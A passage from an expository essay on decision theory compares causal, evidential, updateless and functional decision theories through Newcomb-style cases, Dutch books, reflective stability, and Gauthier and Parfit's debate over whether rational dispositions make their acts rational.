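| Choice and bet | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
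|---|---|---|
| One box, bet right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Suppose the predictor is right 80% of the time. Once the agent has chosen, a bet that the forecast was right is worth 0.8 × $25 − 0.2 × $75 = $5, and the opposite bet is worth −$5. Under both CDT and EDT she bets that the forecast was right. But whether she took one box or both, she would have been $50 richer if she had made the other choice and the opposite bet, whatever the forecast was.

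Followers of CDT therefore choose a sequence that they know to be worse than an identifiable alternative. Ahmed admits that followers of EDT do too, but he argues that "you could have done better" can't be a reason to prefer CDT if it applies equally to both rules. An evidentialist can also explain why this doesn't trouble her. With an 80% accurate predictor, taking one box and betting that the forecast was right returns $85 on average, while the alternative that dominates it returns $15.

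Neal replies that no ordinary predictor could create this situation. Someone who uses CDT to choose a complete plan will reject the two dominated plans and waver between the others. If she leans towards taking both boxes and betting that the forecast was wrong, she becomes more confident that the opaque box is empty, so taking one box looks better. But if she leans towards taking one box, taking both looks better. Neal imagines her pressing a button to switch her tentative choice until an unseen timer runs out. Her final choice would be effectively random and might depend on something as trivial as an uncomfortable chair. The problem requires a predictor that is right more than 75% of the time, and a predictor that used statistics couldn't be that accurate about her.

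A predictor that simulated her thoughts in detail might manage it, but then she wouldn't know whether she was the real participant or the simulation. Suppose she thinks both are equally likely and is almost sure that her counterpart will take one box and bet that the forecast was right. Doing the same is then worth nearly $125 to her, and no other plan is worth more than about $100. CDT therefore recommends the same plan as EDT, and she has no reason to change it when she bets. Neal himself doubts that a simulation could stay accurate for someone who was wavering.

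His reply works best against a chooser who expects to stick to a complete plan. A chooser who foresees that she will bet on the forecast being right compares only two rows of the table. If q is her credence that the forecast was one-boxing, taking one box is worth 200q − 75 and taking both is worth 25, so she takes one box if q is above one half. As she leans towards one-boxing, q rises and one-boxing looks even better to her. Her decision is therefore stable, and a predictor might well learn to foresee it from facts about people like her. Neal objects that a thoughtful person shouldn't let her first impressions decide for her, but this objection doesn't show that she is unpredictable.

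Neal wonders whether his argument also shows that Adversarial Offer is impossible, but he doesn't work this out. It would be harder to show, because the seller in that case needs to predict the buyer's choice only slightly better than chance, and a buyer who broke ties in a regular way would let her do so.

### Is this like an ordinary sure loss?

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and philosophers often use Dutch books to argue that credences should obey the laws of probability. Suppose a man has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it won't. He thinks 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If he buys both tickets, he pays $1.20 and gets back $1, so he loses 20 cents whatever the weather.

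The seller of these tickets doesn't have to predict anything. She needs to know only what the buyer would pay for them, and he can discover the loss by adding up those prices. In Adversarial Offer, by contrast, the buyer loses only because the contents of the boxes are correlated with his choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that he would lose even if the seller knew no more about the contents than he does. Somebody else could make the predictions, fill the boxes and hand them to a seller who never looks inside.

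Someone could design a game to punish any rule, but this one is not rigged against followers of CDT, because the buyer can leave with all his money and chooses not to. He also predicts the loss. On Monday he values Tuesday's purchase at −25 cents, and on Tuesday he values it at 50 cents or more, although he has learned nothing new about the boxes. His valuations are inconsistent, like the prices the man puts on rain, and this is a defect in a rule for making decisions over time.

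But it is weaker evidence of irrationality than the inconsistent prices. The man with the tickets can correct his credences without changing his beliefs about how acts lead to outcomes. The buyer would have to decline a box that he now thinks is worth more than its price, and a causalist who judges each choice separately will say that this would be irrational too. Abram Demski, who thinks that only CDT is open to this kind of Dutch book, isn't sure how much weight such arguments should have. Weatherson and Wells have shown that EDT also loses money in some sequences of choices. But Oesterheld and Conitzer note that some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility are Dutch book arguments. A causalist who relies on those can't dismiss this argument merely because it uses a Dutch book.

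Adversarial Offer doesn't show that two-boxing is irrational, although Oesterheld and Conitzer call it a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. The table of the buyer's profits shows that neither purchase dominates buying nothing, so he can decline without violating dominance. Under a rule that Oesterheld and Conitzer describe, he considers several probability distributions instead of one and judges each option by the distribution on which it does worst. Each box is probably empty on some distribution, so he values it at less than its price and buys neither. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is $1,000 better than one-boxing on every distribution, so he still takes both boxes. Under the same rule, the woman in Damascus would buy Ahmed's coin. But the rule can also lead him to refuse good bets when his evidence is vague.

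## Would an agent keep its own rule, and would that make the rule rational?

An agent who follows CDT often has reason to wish she followed a different rule. In Adversarial Offer, the buyer pays on Monday to avoid a purchase he knows he would choose to make on Tuesday. A CDT agent who expects to face Newcomb's predictor would pay a great deal to become a one-boxer before the prediction is made. A decision rule is reflectively stable if an agent who used it to choose among rules would keep it. Many critics of CDT consider its lack of reflective stability a serious fault. Its defenders reply that CDT can be right about how to act even when it recommends its own replacement.

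### Committing before the forecast

Suppose the agent hears about Newcomb's problem a week before a 99% accurate predictor examines her. If she does nothing, she will take both boxes and can expect about $11,000. If she binds herself to taking one box, perhaps by signing a contract with a ruinous penalty for taking the other, she can expect $990,000. Her commitment would help cause the forecast, so under CDT she should pay any price below $979,000 for it. The day after the forecast, she would refuse the same contract even if it were free, because it would cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing.

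With two transparent boxes, followers of EDT would want to bind themselves too. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that a commitment to leave the $1,000 on finding the million raises an agent's expected winnings to $990,010. An agent who hasn't made that commitment must depart from ordinary CDT in two ways to act as though she had. She must choose a whole decision rule instead of an act, and she must stop conditioning on what she sees. Neither change is enough alone. If she compares rules but takes the full box as given, leaving the $1,000 still only loses her money. If she compares only acts, she takes both boxes even when she ignores what she sees, because neither act influences the forecast.

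### The rule a causal chooser would adopt

An agent who could rewrite her decision rule would want to do well against every future predictor, but a follower of CDT would not necessarily adopt FDT. *Son of CDT*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, describes the rule she would write for a successor. The successor takes one box if the predictor examined the successor, but both boxes if the predictor examined the original agent.

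Suppose an agent changes her rule on Monday. One predictor scanned her brain on Sunday and another scans it on Tuesday. Both fill their boxes on Wednesday, and she chooses on Thursday. On Monday she can still influence Tuesday's scan but not Sunday's, so she writes a rule that treats the two predictors differently.

| Predictor's information | CDT throughout | CDT until Monday, then the rule she adopts | FDT throughout |
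|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday's scan | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| Tuesday's scan | Both boxes | One box | One box |

Her decision on Monday didn't affect Sunday's scan, so she sees no gain in leaving $1,000 behind when she faces Sunday's predictor, even though it doesn't fill its boxes until Wednesday and may have foreseen from the scan that she would change her rule. The new rule isn't CDT, because on Thursday she takes one box from Tuesday's predictor even though taking both would get her $1,000 more. It isn't FDT either, because under FDT an accurate model of her reasoning matters whether it was made before or after she adopted the rule.

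Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, show how this exemption for earlier forecasts could be costly. They imagine an artificial agent that trades on the stock market and a researcher who can read its code and predict its behavior perfectly. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, but will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. A CDT agent pays once the virus is out, but if it can rewrite itself before the researcher gets its code, it will make itself refuse. In a variant called Retro Blackmail, the researcher already has the original code. The agent then reasons that rewriting itself can't influence a forecast based on that code, so it remains open to blackmail.

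For a programmer who uses CDT, the best choice also depends on whether she acts before or after her program is copied. In Soares and Fallenstein's Prisoner's Dilemma, two identical programs get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. If she can edit one program after the copying, she should make it defect, since her edit won't affect the other. If she writes the program before the copying, she should make it cooperate.

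### When does a rule recommend itself?

In 1982, Brian Skyrms asked under what conditions a decision rule would recommend itself for a whole series of problems. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, makes the question precise using comprehensive strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem an agent might face. Relative to given credences and utilities, a rule recommends itself if the strategies its followers carry out are among those it ranks highest.

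Sensible rules can fail this test for uninteresting reasons. Someone who knows that a coin landed heads, but expects to forget it before she can bet, would prefer to be someone who always bets on heads. Someone who expects that in old age she will care only about money may now prefer a strategy of lifelong generosity. Meacham sets such cases aside by considering only agents who expect to update normally, keep their values and follow their rule, but CDT and EDT still fail the test for these agents.

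Another of Soares and Fallenstein's blackmail cases shows how badly EDT can fail. An agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether the scandal has happened, and can predict the agent perfectly, sends it a request for $100 million in just two situations: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. Once the request arrives, paying is conclusive evidence that there is no scandal, so a follower of EDT pays. Before any request, the two policies have these expected costs:

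- Pay if asked: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million
- Refuse if asked: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

EDT therefore recommends refusing as a policy and paying as an act. CDT recommends refusing in both cases, because paying never prevents a scandal.

Reflective stability alone is a weak reason to favor a rule, since a worthless rule could include an instruction never to change it. Instability is not always a fault either, since a predictor could punish agents for following even a good rule until they wanted a different one. CDT's instability counts against two-boxing only if there is some connection between a disposition being worth having and being rational to act on.

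### From a good disposition to a rational act

The usual argument for that connection goes as follows:

1. Before the forecast, the best disposition for the agent to have is one to take a single box.
2. So it is rational for her to acquire that disposition.
3. If it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it.
4. So it is rational for her to take one box, even after the forecast.

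Causalists accept the first two steps and reject the third. MacIntosh (1991) calls the third step the inheritance principle in *Retaliation Rationalized*, because the act is supposed to inherit its rationality from the disposition.

David Gauthier relied on this principle in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) when he tried to show that self-interested people have reason to keep agreements they could profitably break. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, explains Gauthier's two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser performs whichever act has the highest expected value for her. A constrained maximiser does her part in a mutually beneficial arrangement, provided she expects to do better by cooperating than if nobody cooperated.

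If p is an agent's credence that her partner will cooperate, then with the same payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2p and defecting has one of 2p + 1, so a straightforward maximiser always defects. A constrained maximiser compares 2p with the 1 she would get from mutual defection, and cooperates if p is above one half.

Gauthier thought it better to be a constrained maximiser because other people can often tell what someone intends. Suppose everyone else is a constrained maximiser and reliably recognises others of the same kind. A constrained maximiser then gets 2, while a straightforward maximiser gets 3 if she passes for a constrained one and 1 if she doesn't. If her chance of passing is u, she averages 1 + 2u, which is less than 2 when u is below one half. The argument therefore depends on people's intentions being fairly easy to detect, as Newcomb's problem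 depends on a fairly reliable predictor.

Other philosophers built related rules with different accounts of what makes the later act rational:

- **Edward McClennen** defended "resolute choice". A resolute chooser adopts the plan with the best prospects and carries it out, even at a stage where she would otherwise have done something else. A hitchhiker who plans in the desert to pay her driver will therefore pay in the city. McClennen thought that being rational should help people achieve their aims, not handicap them. His rule covers only plans the agent has actually made.
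- **Fisher's** *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* tries to repair Gauthier's version. Fisher assesses dispositions from a "critical point", which in Newcomb's problem comes before the agent visits the predictor. She then needs no earlier plan. But if the predictor examined the state of the world before she was born, a critical point within her lifetime comes too late for her disposition to influence the forecast.
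- **Meacham** describes a "cohesive" rule, under which an agent performs the act she would have bound herself to at the start, whether or not she ever thought about it.

Fisher thinks intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer either this theory or CDT, and argues instead that judging dispositions better serves the purposes people use the idea of rationality for. That seems right if the purpose is to decide which habits to teach, but less clear for advising someone who faces a choice, which is also a common purpose.

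Meacham's cohesive rule ranks comprehensive strategies by expected utility, much as UDT ranks policies, using both the agent's initial credences and her initial utilities. The expected utility can be causal or evidential.

Meacham admits that the cohesive rule has odd results. In one example, an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but believes that she will start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so the rule recommends going, even though she expects to drink once she is there. Under CDT or EDT, she takes her weakness into account and stays at home.

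### Bombs and coconuts

Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, attacks the inheritance principle with a story about two people on a desert island, each of whom can see what the other is disposed to do. One keeps threatening to explode a bomb to make the other his slave. The victim protects himself by becoming disposed to ignore all threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. It was rational for the victim to acquire his disposition, but Parfit thinks it would plainly be irrational to act on it now and die.

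Gauthier at first accepted that the victim should refuse. He later gave a better answer, that it is rational to act on a disposition only while one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better overall. The fatal threat removes that reason, so the victim can hand over the coconut.

This version of the principle fits many people's judgements about the cases that cause problems for policy-based rules. It supports paying the driver, because the hitchhiker owes her life to her disposition to pay. It doesn't support taking Left when the bomb is there, because in that case a disposition to take Left hasn't helped the chooser. It also doesn't support paying after a lost coin toss.

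Parfit then supposes that the victim would have died some time ago if he hadn't become a threat-ignorer, and that rescuers have just landed, so he will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. Because his disposition gave him extra years of life, it has been beneficial overall, and Gauthier's revised principle implies that he should still refuse and be blown to pieces. Parfit sees no reason why the victim should act on the disposition just because it benefited him in the past.

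Gauthier could retreat again and say that a disposition justifies an act only if the disposition is beneficial to have at the time of acting. The table applies all three versions to people who acquired the relevant disposition beforehand. Where a version doesn't support the disposition, the table gives the act that now has the better result.

| Case | If acquiring the disposition was reasonable | If acquiring it was beneficial overall | If having it is beneficial now |
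|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, after the forecast | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Hitchhiker, after the rescue | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| Bomb already in Left | Left | Right | Right |
| Coconut, original story | Refuse | Hand it over | Hand it over |
| Coconut, disposition once saved his life | Refuse | Refuse | Hand it over |

None of the three versions supports one-boxing while avoiding both of Parfit's coconut cases. The last version also fails to support keeping a promise that one could secretly break, which was what Gauthier most wanted to defend. Parfit points out that being trustworthy benefits a person while she negotiates an agreement, but that she may be better off without that trait when the time comes to keep the agreement.

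In Parfit's other example, adapted from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to start killing the man's children. The robber may kill the whole family even if he gets the money. The man takes a drag that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees that threats are now useless and will soon leave. In the meantime, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that such acts are useful because they convince the robber that the man is insane. Parfit therefore stipulates that the robber saw him take the drug and needs no convincing. The acts then do only harm, but Gauthier still has to call them rational because they come from an advantageous disposition.

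This second example is less of a problem for UDT. A follower of UDT can compare policies that differ in a single act, and "refuse to open the safe, and leave the manuscripts alone" is better than the drugged man's policy if the robber can foresee that the man would follow it. Gauthier, by contrast, evaluates the dispositions people can acquire, some of which combine useful acts with crazy ones. The coconut story is a problem for both kinds of rule, because the bomber responds to exactly what the victim would do when threatened.

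Gauthier also argued that nobody can consistently endorse a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit answers that the benefit comes from having the disposition, and that the acts can be an unwelcome side effect, just as a patient may choose a medicine that she knows will make her sick without thinking the sickness does her any good. A one-boxer will object that people choose their acts, unlike their nausea, but that is a reason to assess the acts separately from the disposition, as Parfit does.

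### Can a rule support its own replacement?

Gauthier's original argument started from the ordinary view that people should maximise their expected benefit. He argued that, by this standard, people would benefit from adopting his own view instead, and concluded that his view was correct. Parfit reports the philosopher Shelly Kagan's objection that if the ordinary view is true, Gauthier's view is false, since the two conflict. If the ordinary view is false, the fact that it recommends believing Gauthier's view is no evidence that his view is correct.

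The objection applies equally to the argument that CDT must be wrong because its followers would replace it. If CDT is the correct standard for acts, the one-boxing rule they adopt is useful but incorrect. If CDT is incorrect, its endorsement of that rule is no reason to accept it. A critic can avoid the dilemma by requiring any correct rule to recommend itself, but then she must defend that requirement without appealing to CDT.

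She also has to restrict it. Parfit imagines a demon who rewards people for believing that an act is rational only if the agent's name is Bertie and he is wearing a pink bow tie. People would benefit from holding this belief, but it would still be false. Chappell's forum post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* uses Parfit's argument against Yudkowsky's idea that rational agents should "win". Similar examples there drew the reply that UDT's defenders care only about situations that reward people for what they would do, not for how they think. That restriction excludes the demon but not the coconut story.

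Chappell also questions Yudkowsky's claim that the only thing a two-boxer envies about a one-boxer is her choice. The two-boxer would like to have had the one-boxer's disposition when the predictor examined her, and then to take both boxes unexpectedly. A good predictor makes that combination nearly impossible, but the wish is consistent. She can want a one-boxer's disposition while still considering two-boxing the best act.

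### Must a disposition stay rational after it fails?

Gauthier thought nuclear deterrence supported his view. Suppose a nuclear attack would do 100 units of harm and retaliation would add 50. A country has a 50% chance of being attacked if it doesn't firmly intend to retaliate, and a 1% chance if it does. The intention reduces expected harm from 0.5 × 100 = 50 to 0.01 × 150 = 1.5, but it can't work unless the enemy believes the country would act on it. Gauthier concluded that if it is rational to form this intention, retaliating must be rational too.

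Mark Vorobej objected that the best disposition changes once the enemy has attacked. Deterrence has failed by then, so a disposition to retaliate can only add 50 units of harm. Even if an act is rational whenever it comes from the best disposition, the best disposition is now not to retaliate. Gauthier could reply that it is best to be someone who stands by old dispositions, since otherwise no threat would be credible. MacIntosh answers that this also changes after the attack, when it is best to be someone who reconsiders.

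The argument from disposition to act also faces this difficulty in Newcomb's problem, where the best disposition changes once the predictor has made its forecast. A one-boxer can use the inheritance principle only if she also explains why the earlier assessment has priority over the later one. Gauthier, Fisher and Meacham each choose an earlier time, but the principle doesn't specify a time.

MacIntosh thinks that retaliation can be rational, but for a different reason. Before the attack, someone who wants to minimise harm has reason to change her preferences so that she would want to retaliate. If she succeeds and the enemy attacks, retaliating best satisfies her new preferences. A causal chooser could similarly prepare for Newcomb's problem by teaching herself to detest taking both boxes. She would then take one box while still following CDT. Like a contract, this works only if she does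 it early enough to influence the forecast.

### Is it a fault to be unable to bind oneself?

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended standard decision theory in 2004 by arguing that agents suffer such losses because they have no way to commit themselves. Their main example, as Meacham presents it, is Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes in two minutes. A piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden and she loses 10.

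Eve thinks that taking one piece won't affect whether she takes the others. Whether she takes finitely or infinitely many of those, the piece in front of her makes her slightly better off. She therefore takes every piece and finishes at −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing them all. If she could bind herself, she would commit to some large finite number of pieces and stay in Eden with nearly all of the apple. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that Eve is perfectly rational. She does badly because she can't bind herself, which they regard as a misfortune and not a failure of reason.

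Meacham generalizes their reply into the principle that a bad result is no objection to a rule if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. On this principle, several of the losses described so far would not count against the rules that lead to them. For example, if she could bind herself, an evidentialist choosing between bets on the Yankees and the Red Sox would commit to betting on the Yankees before hearing any announcement. Likewise, the buyer in the two-stage version of Adversarial Offer would commit on Monday to buying nothing, and so keep his 20 cents.

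It would also excuse a version of Death in Damascus that Meacham takes from Reed Richter. A tired, thirsty man is an hour's walk from both Damascus and Aleppo, with five hours left before jackals come. As he nears one city, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting there, so under CDT he turns back. He wanders for four extra hours before he has to choose the nearer city. If he could bind himself to either destination, he would walk straight there.

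But the principle doesn't protect causalists against the argument from wealth. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, none of her commitments can influence it, so even a follower of CDT who can bind herself takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000. An evidentialist who can bind herself no longer loses money in the cases that causalists use in reply. Meacham points out that the principle therefore strengthens the complaint that two-boxers end up poor. The principle also wouldn't help the buyer in the one-stage version of Adversarial Offer, since he has no earlier opportunity to commit.

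Meacham rejects the principle. An agent who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different decision problem, and doing well in that problem doesn't justify what she does in this one. He compares this defence to defending CDT's advice in Damascus by saying that the woman would have an even chance of survival if she had a coin whose fall Death couldn't predict, when she has no such coin. He accepts a weaker excuse, that a rule isn't at fault for a loss no rule could avoid without binding. This doesn't excuse Eve's loss, because the cohesive rule allows her to stop after a large finite number of pieces without a prior commitment.

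He is right that Eve could avoid her loss, but it is harder to say whether avoiding it is rational. A follower of the cohesive rule who stops after 100 pieces turns down piece 101, even though she knows that taking it would leave her better off whatever she does about the rest. A causalist will find that refusal as strange as leaving $1,000 in a transparent box. The apple is therefore another example of a familiar conflict between single acts and whole plans, and it depends on an infinite series of choices that nobody could face.

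### Would users of policy-based rules keep them?

A follower of UDT who assesses rules by her prior credences will rank UDT at least as high as any rival, provided the problems she expects respond only to her policy. She will keep UDT whatever she learns, because she always assesses rules by the same prior. The rule is stable, but only because she never reassesses her policies in the light of new evidence. If she used her current credences after losing a coin toss, she would want a different rule.

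Her choices therefore depend on a prior that may have been badly mistaken. Suppose she once gave 1% credence to the existence of a perfect predictor who pays $1,000,000 to anyone who would burn $1,000 on learning that there is no such predictor. She now learns that there isn't one. By her prior, the policy of burning the money is worth:

0.01 × $1,000,000 − 0.99 × $1,000 = $9,010

Under UDT, she burns the money. If her initial credence had been 0.05%, the policy would have been worth about −$500 and she would keep the money. Two people who now have the same evidence and goals could therefore act differently because one of them once gave an idea slightly more credence.

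Meacham considers three options for which initial credences to use. One is the agent's actual first credences, but these seem arbitrary, since nothing makes them better than later ones. He prefers the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence, which philosophers call ur-priors. The third is the initial credences of an ideal person in her situation. Some philosophers think everyone ought to have the same ur-prior, which would remove the disagreement about burning money, but others think several are reasonable.

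The advice of an updateless rule also depends on how much its user counts as having known at the beginning. Meacham notes that if an evidentialist's initial credences already include the exact contents of both transparent boxes, she would take both even if she could bind herself at the start, because she never expected one-boxing to make her rich. If her initial credences had left the contents open, she would have bound herself to one box.

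Whether an agent would keep its rule also depends on its environment. A follower of FDT would have reason to abandon it if she expected a large reward for abandoning the rule itself. Defenders of FDT exclude such cases as unfair, but a causalist can similarly restrict attention to worlds where nobody predicts or copies the agent. In those worlds, a follower of CDT who can stick to her plans will usually have no reason to change her rule. Neither rule is stable in every environment, so the defenders of each have to argue about which environments should count.

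### What to do and what to commit to

Some writers hope to end the dispute by treating CDT as a theory of what to do now, and UDT and FDT as theories of what to commit to or what kind of agent to build. This proposal works well for choices made before a forecast. A causalist will sign a binding contract to take one box, a follower of FDT will take one box without a contract, and both will program two future copies to cooperate. They may still disagree about whether a person who can no longer break the contract is acting rationally, but the answer doesn't affect the choice.

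The questions are harder to separate when the predictor has already filled the boxes and the agent, who has made no commitment, must decide what to do now. Yudkowsky and Soares meant FDT to cover this choice, and under FDT, she should take only one box. If FDT were only a theory of commitment, it would not apply to her choice, and its defenders would have given up the claim that two-boxers choose wrongly.

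The two camps also sometimes disagree about what to commit to. A causalist who adopts a new rule on Monday will exempt a predictor who scanned her on Sunday, since no commitment can influence a scan that has already taken place. A follower of FDT won't make that exemption if the predictor accurately modelled her reasoning. A causalist and a follower of UDT also disagree about whether to commit to paying in the version of counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of π, once both have learned that the digit is odd. Assessing a commitment requires deciding which credences to use and what to treat as depending on the commitment, and the two camps already disagree about both.

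Defenders of the proposal can reply that the exemption for earlier forecasts makes little difference to people. Hardly anyone has been the subject of a model detailed enough to tell a future follower of FDT from a future follower of the causalist's replacement rule, so a person who commits herself today will do much the same under either. The exemption does matter for the trading program in Retro Blackmail, because the researcher already has its code. Under CDT the program has no reason to rewrite itself and will pay $100 million, while a program that had followed FDT from the start would refuse, and the researcher would have no reason to release the virus.
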